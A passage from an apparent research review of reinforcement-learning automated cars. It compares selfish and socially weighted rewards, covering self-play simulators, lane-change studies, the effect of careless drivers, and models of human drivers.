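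The researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten cars' choices and found one equilibrium, in which every car takes the shorter road and no car can shorten its own trip by switching. This equilibrium also has the lowest total travel time. Yet cars that minimised only their own travel time failed to settle on it with three different learning algorithms.

The remedy was to add a social term. If $t_i$ is driver $i$'s travel time and $t_i^{-j}$ is what it would have been without car $j$ on the road, car $j$ maximises

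$$r_j = -t_j - \beta \sum_{i \ne j} \tanh\!\big(t_i - t_i^{-j}\big).$$

The sum covers either the other automated cars or all other drivers. Both versions brought the cars close to the best outcome, in some cases after about 100 days. The table gives the range of average travel times across the three algorithms, in simulations where the same choices always lead to the same times.

| Reward of the automated cars | Automated cars (seconds) | Human drivers (seconds) |
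|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 62.0–65.7 | 64.4–70.3 |
| With delays to other automated cars | 56.8–57.9 | 50.9–51.9 |
| With delays to all drivers | 57.7–59.2 | 51.1–51.7 |

The human drivers gained more than the automated cars did, even when the automated cars' reward left them out.

This social term is large. The tanh function never exceeds 1, and with times in seconds it is already 0.995 for a three-second delay. In these runs $\beta$ is 200, so delaying one other driver by three seconds counts as much as 199 seconds of a car's own time, on a trip that takes about a minute. The cars were almost purely altruistic, but the equilibrium didn't change because taking the shorter road is good for everyone. Psarou and colleagues assume that individual and collective interests align when they prove that the equilibrium doesn't change, but that assumption fails on Pigou's two roads.

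Counting other drivers in the reward helped here, but it ruined training in Peng and colleagues' scenes. One likely reason is that the social term compares each day with a rerun without car $j$. Like a difference reward, this removes most of the variation that other drivers cause, whereas a plain average keeps all of it. It may also matter that a commuter makes one choice per day, while a car at a roundabout makes hundreds. The drawback is that each combination of choices needs ten extra simulations.

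Psarou and colleagues also tried the method on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, where individual and common interests do differ. Ten of the 111 travellers used automated cars. With the social term, which counts delays to all drivers, total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds. This 0.02% gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Six of the automated cars got faster and four got slower. One car saved 7.1 seconds, about as much as all ten combined. The benefit of the social term is therefore still unproven where interests conflict.

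### Selfish lane changes that help others

Interests can also coincide for physical reasons. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, simulate a three-lane ring road one kilometre long with roughly 45 to 130 cars, of which 25%, 50% or 75% are automated. The automated cars learn only when to change lanes, and a fixed formula controls how they follow the car ahead. Each one maximises

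$$R_i = w_1 u_i - w_2 I_i,$$

where $u_i$ is its own speed and $I_i$ is 1 when it changes lane and 0 otherwise.

In the simulation, automated cars can follow each other with a time gap of 1 second, compared with 1.25 seconds behind human-driven cars, so they save road space by driving in groups. After training, they changed lanes less often and formed groups. In one run with 75% automated cars, they mostly took the middle and left lanes, while the human-driven cars moved to the right. The highest traffic flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles per hour per lane, depending on the share of automated cars. The researchers estimate that the human-driven cars got about 65% of the road space that this sorting freed up.

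In some of the 12 settings, the claim that everybody benefits holds only because Chen, Li and Zhang count a group of cars as no worse off if its average speed falls by up to 4%. They include the lane-change penalty partly to limit the effect on surrounding traffic, so it isn't purely selfish. All the automated cars use the same network, as if they belonged to one company.

The most important limitation for the shared-reward question is that the study compares its cars with a standard lane-changing rule and not with cars that maximise total speed, so we don't know how much a shared reward could have added. The study shows that separate rewards needn't lead to a bad outcome, but it does so on a road where grouping helps both the cars that group and the cars around them. No car has to open a gap at its own expense, unlike the lane car in the merging example.

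### Separate rewards on a larger scale

Nocturne, the simulator by Vinitsky and colleagues, defines driving as a POSG in which each driver has a 120-degree field of view that reaches 80 metres and can be blocked by other vehicles. The recorded scenes leave out traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists. Each car gets a bonus of 80 for reaching the place where the recorded driver ended up, plus small rewards for getting closer to it. A car that crashes is removed from the scene and loses the rest of its own reward, but the other car's loss does not affect its reward.

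After three billion training steps, 71.7% of the cars reached their goals and 20.3% collided with a vehicle or the edge of the road. Of the cars that only imitated the recordings, 25.3% reached their goals and 38.2% collided. Even replaying the human drivers' paths gives a collision rate of 4.9%, apparently because of errors in the data.

Most of the failures happened where a car had to wait for or merge with another. About a quarter of the recorded vehicles crossed another vehicle's path, and results got sharply worse as the number of crossings rose. Vinitsky and colleagues also mixed cars from different training runs and found no sign of incompatible conventions, though cars at this level of skill may not have had any conventions.

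Later systems with separate rewards did far better. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained cars for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, which generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting policy, trained without human data, set records on three driving benchmarks. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

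The amount of practice probably explains much of the difference between this result and the jams at Peng and colleagues' crossing. Their cars had a little over 2,000 hours of individual driving, or about 83 days. Sisask and colleagues, who model their rewards on Gigaflow's, trained one network on 57 years of driving and another on 630. In their 63 junction tests, self-interested cars got through every encounter without a crash, so rewarding each car only for its own driving evidently doesn't make jams in the middle of a crossing inevitable.

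The cars in these systems also see much more than Nocturne's. Sisask and colleagues give each car the exact position and speed of up to 63 nearby objects, including any behind a wall, and list this as a basic limitation. The success of self-play is therefore stronger evidence that it can handle separate rewards than that it can handle partial observability, the other main difficulty in a POSG.

Perfect sight may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about road rules. Pal and colleagues' cars learned to use traffic lights and usually let the first car to arrive go first. Sisask and colleagues' cars showed no sign of using stop lines, and hiding the lines changed only one of the 63 encounters. But Pal and colleagues found that cars rely on such aids mainly when they see badly, and a car with perfect information can manage without them. The two studies also measured different things,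 since the first car to arrive doesn't always have legal priority.

### One careless driver is enough

Sisask and colleagues give each car a random collision penalty, so their training data show what happens when drivers have different incentives to avoid crashes. Cars with a penalty coefficient below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, are hardly penalized for crashing. Pairs of two such cars make up only 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Just under a fifth of all pairs include such a car, but 49% of collisions do.

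If one driver is careless, the other driver's care makes little difference. This limits what a fleet can achieve by giving its own cars a considerate reward if other drivers' rewards stay the same. It also supports counting crashes in everyone's reward, because both drivers have to be careful to avoid a crash.

Other failures come from gaps in the reward. On CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, Sisask and colleagues' cars scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. About 16% of the red-light violations the researchers examined came from cars that drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the reward penalized only crossing the line. A shared reward with the same gap would have encouraged the same behavior.

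Pedestrians in that study had no reward of their own and followed fixed paths. The cars stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together and gives each type its own reward, goals and way of moving, which is closer to a real street but further from a Dec-POMDP. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains cars on images instead of exact positions, which brings back some of the uncertainty that earlier self-play left out.

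None of these systems includes a comparison with a shared reward, so we can't tell from them whether cars would drive better as a team. They do show that cars can learn to drive competently without a shared reward.

### What recordings of people add

Simulated cars can't show how far human drivers share a reward. Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated drivers' social value orientation, expressed as an angle, from their movements. Their method treats an encounter as a game and finds the angles whose equilibrium behaviour best matches what the drivers do. Allowing for these angles reduced the error in predicting human drivers' paths by 25% on recordings of American motorway traffic.

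This suggests that the angle captures something real about how people drive. It doesn't establish how altruistic they are, because the estimate depends on the reward the researchers assume for each driver.

Chen, Li and Zhang cite their earlier estimate, from recordings of real traffic, that cars took 81% of the road space the two groups gained when cars and lorries kept apart, and lorries took 19%. Drivers can evidently reach an arrangement that helps both groups but benefits one far more, and explaining it doesn't require a shared reward.

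The harder question is how people respond to an automated car once they know how it drives. Recorded drivers can't respond, because they follow the same path whatever the automated car does. The usual alternative is a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which controls the other cars in Sisask and colleagues' tests on recorded scenes and in both Chen studies. Rahmani and colleagues warn that such formulas reproduce traffic as a whole but poorly capture how individual drivers vary and adapt.

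Sisask and colleagues conclude that their cars rely too heavily on the cooperation of others, a weakness that shows even against these simple opponents. In 11% of the failures they examined on the recorded scenes, their car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In other tests, their car pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming vehicle, and both braked and stayed there. During training, the other driver was always a copy of the same network. *SPACeR* (2025) makes the more general point that policies trained this way can drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

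None of these tests can show the opposite problem, in which people take advantage of a cautious car, because the other drivers in them are recordings or fixed formulas that can't learn that a certain kind of car always gives way. Real drivers might learn this, and everyone who did would then go ahead of the automated car.
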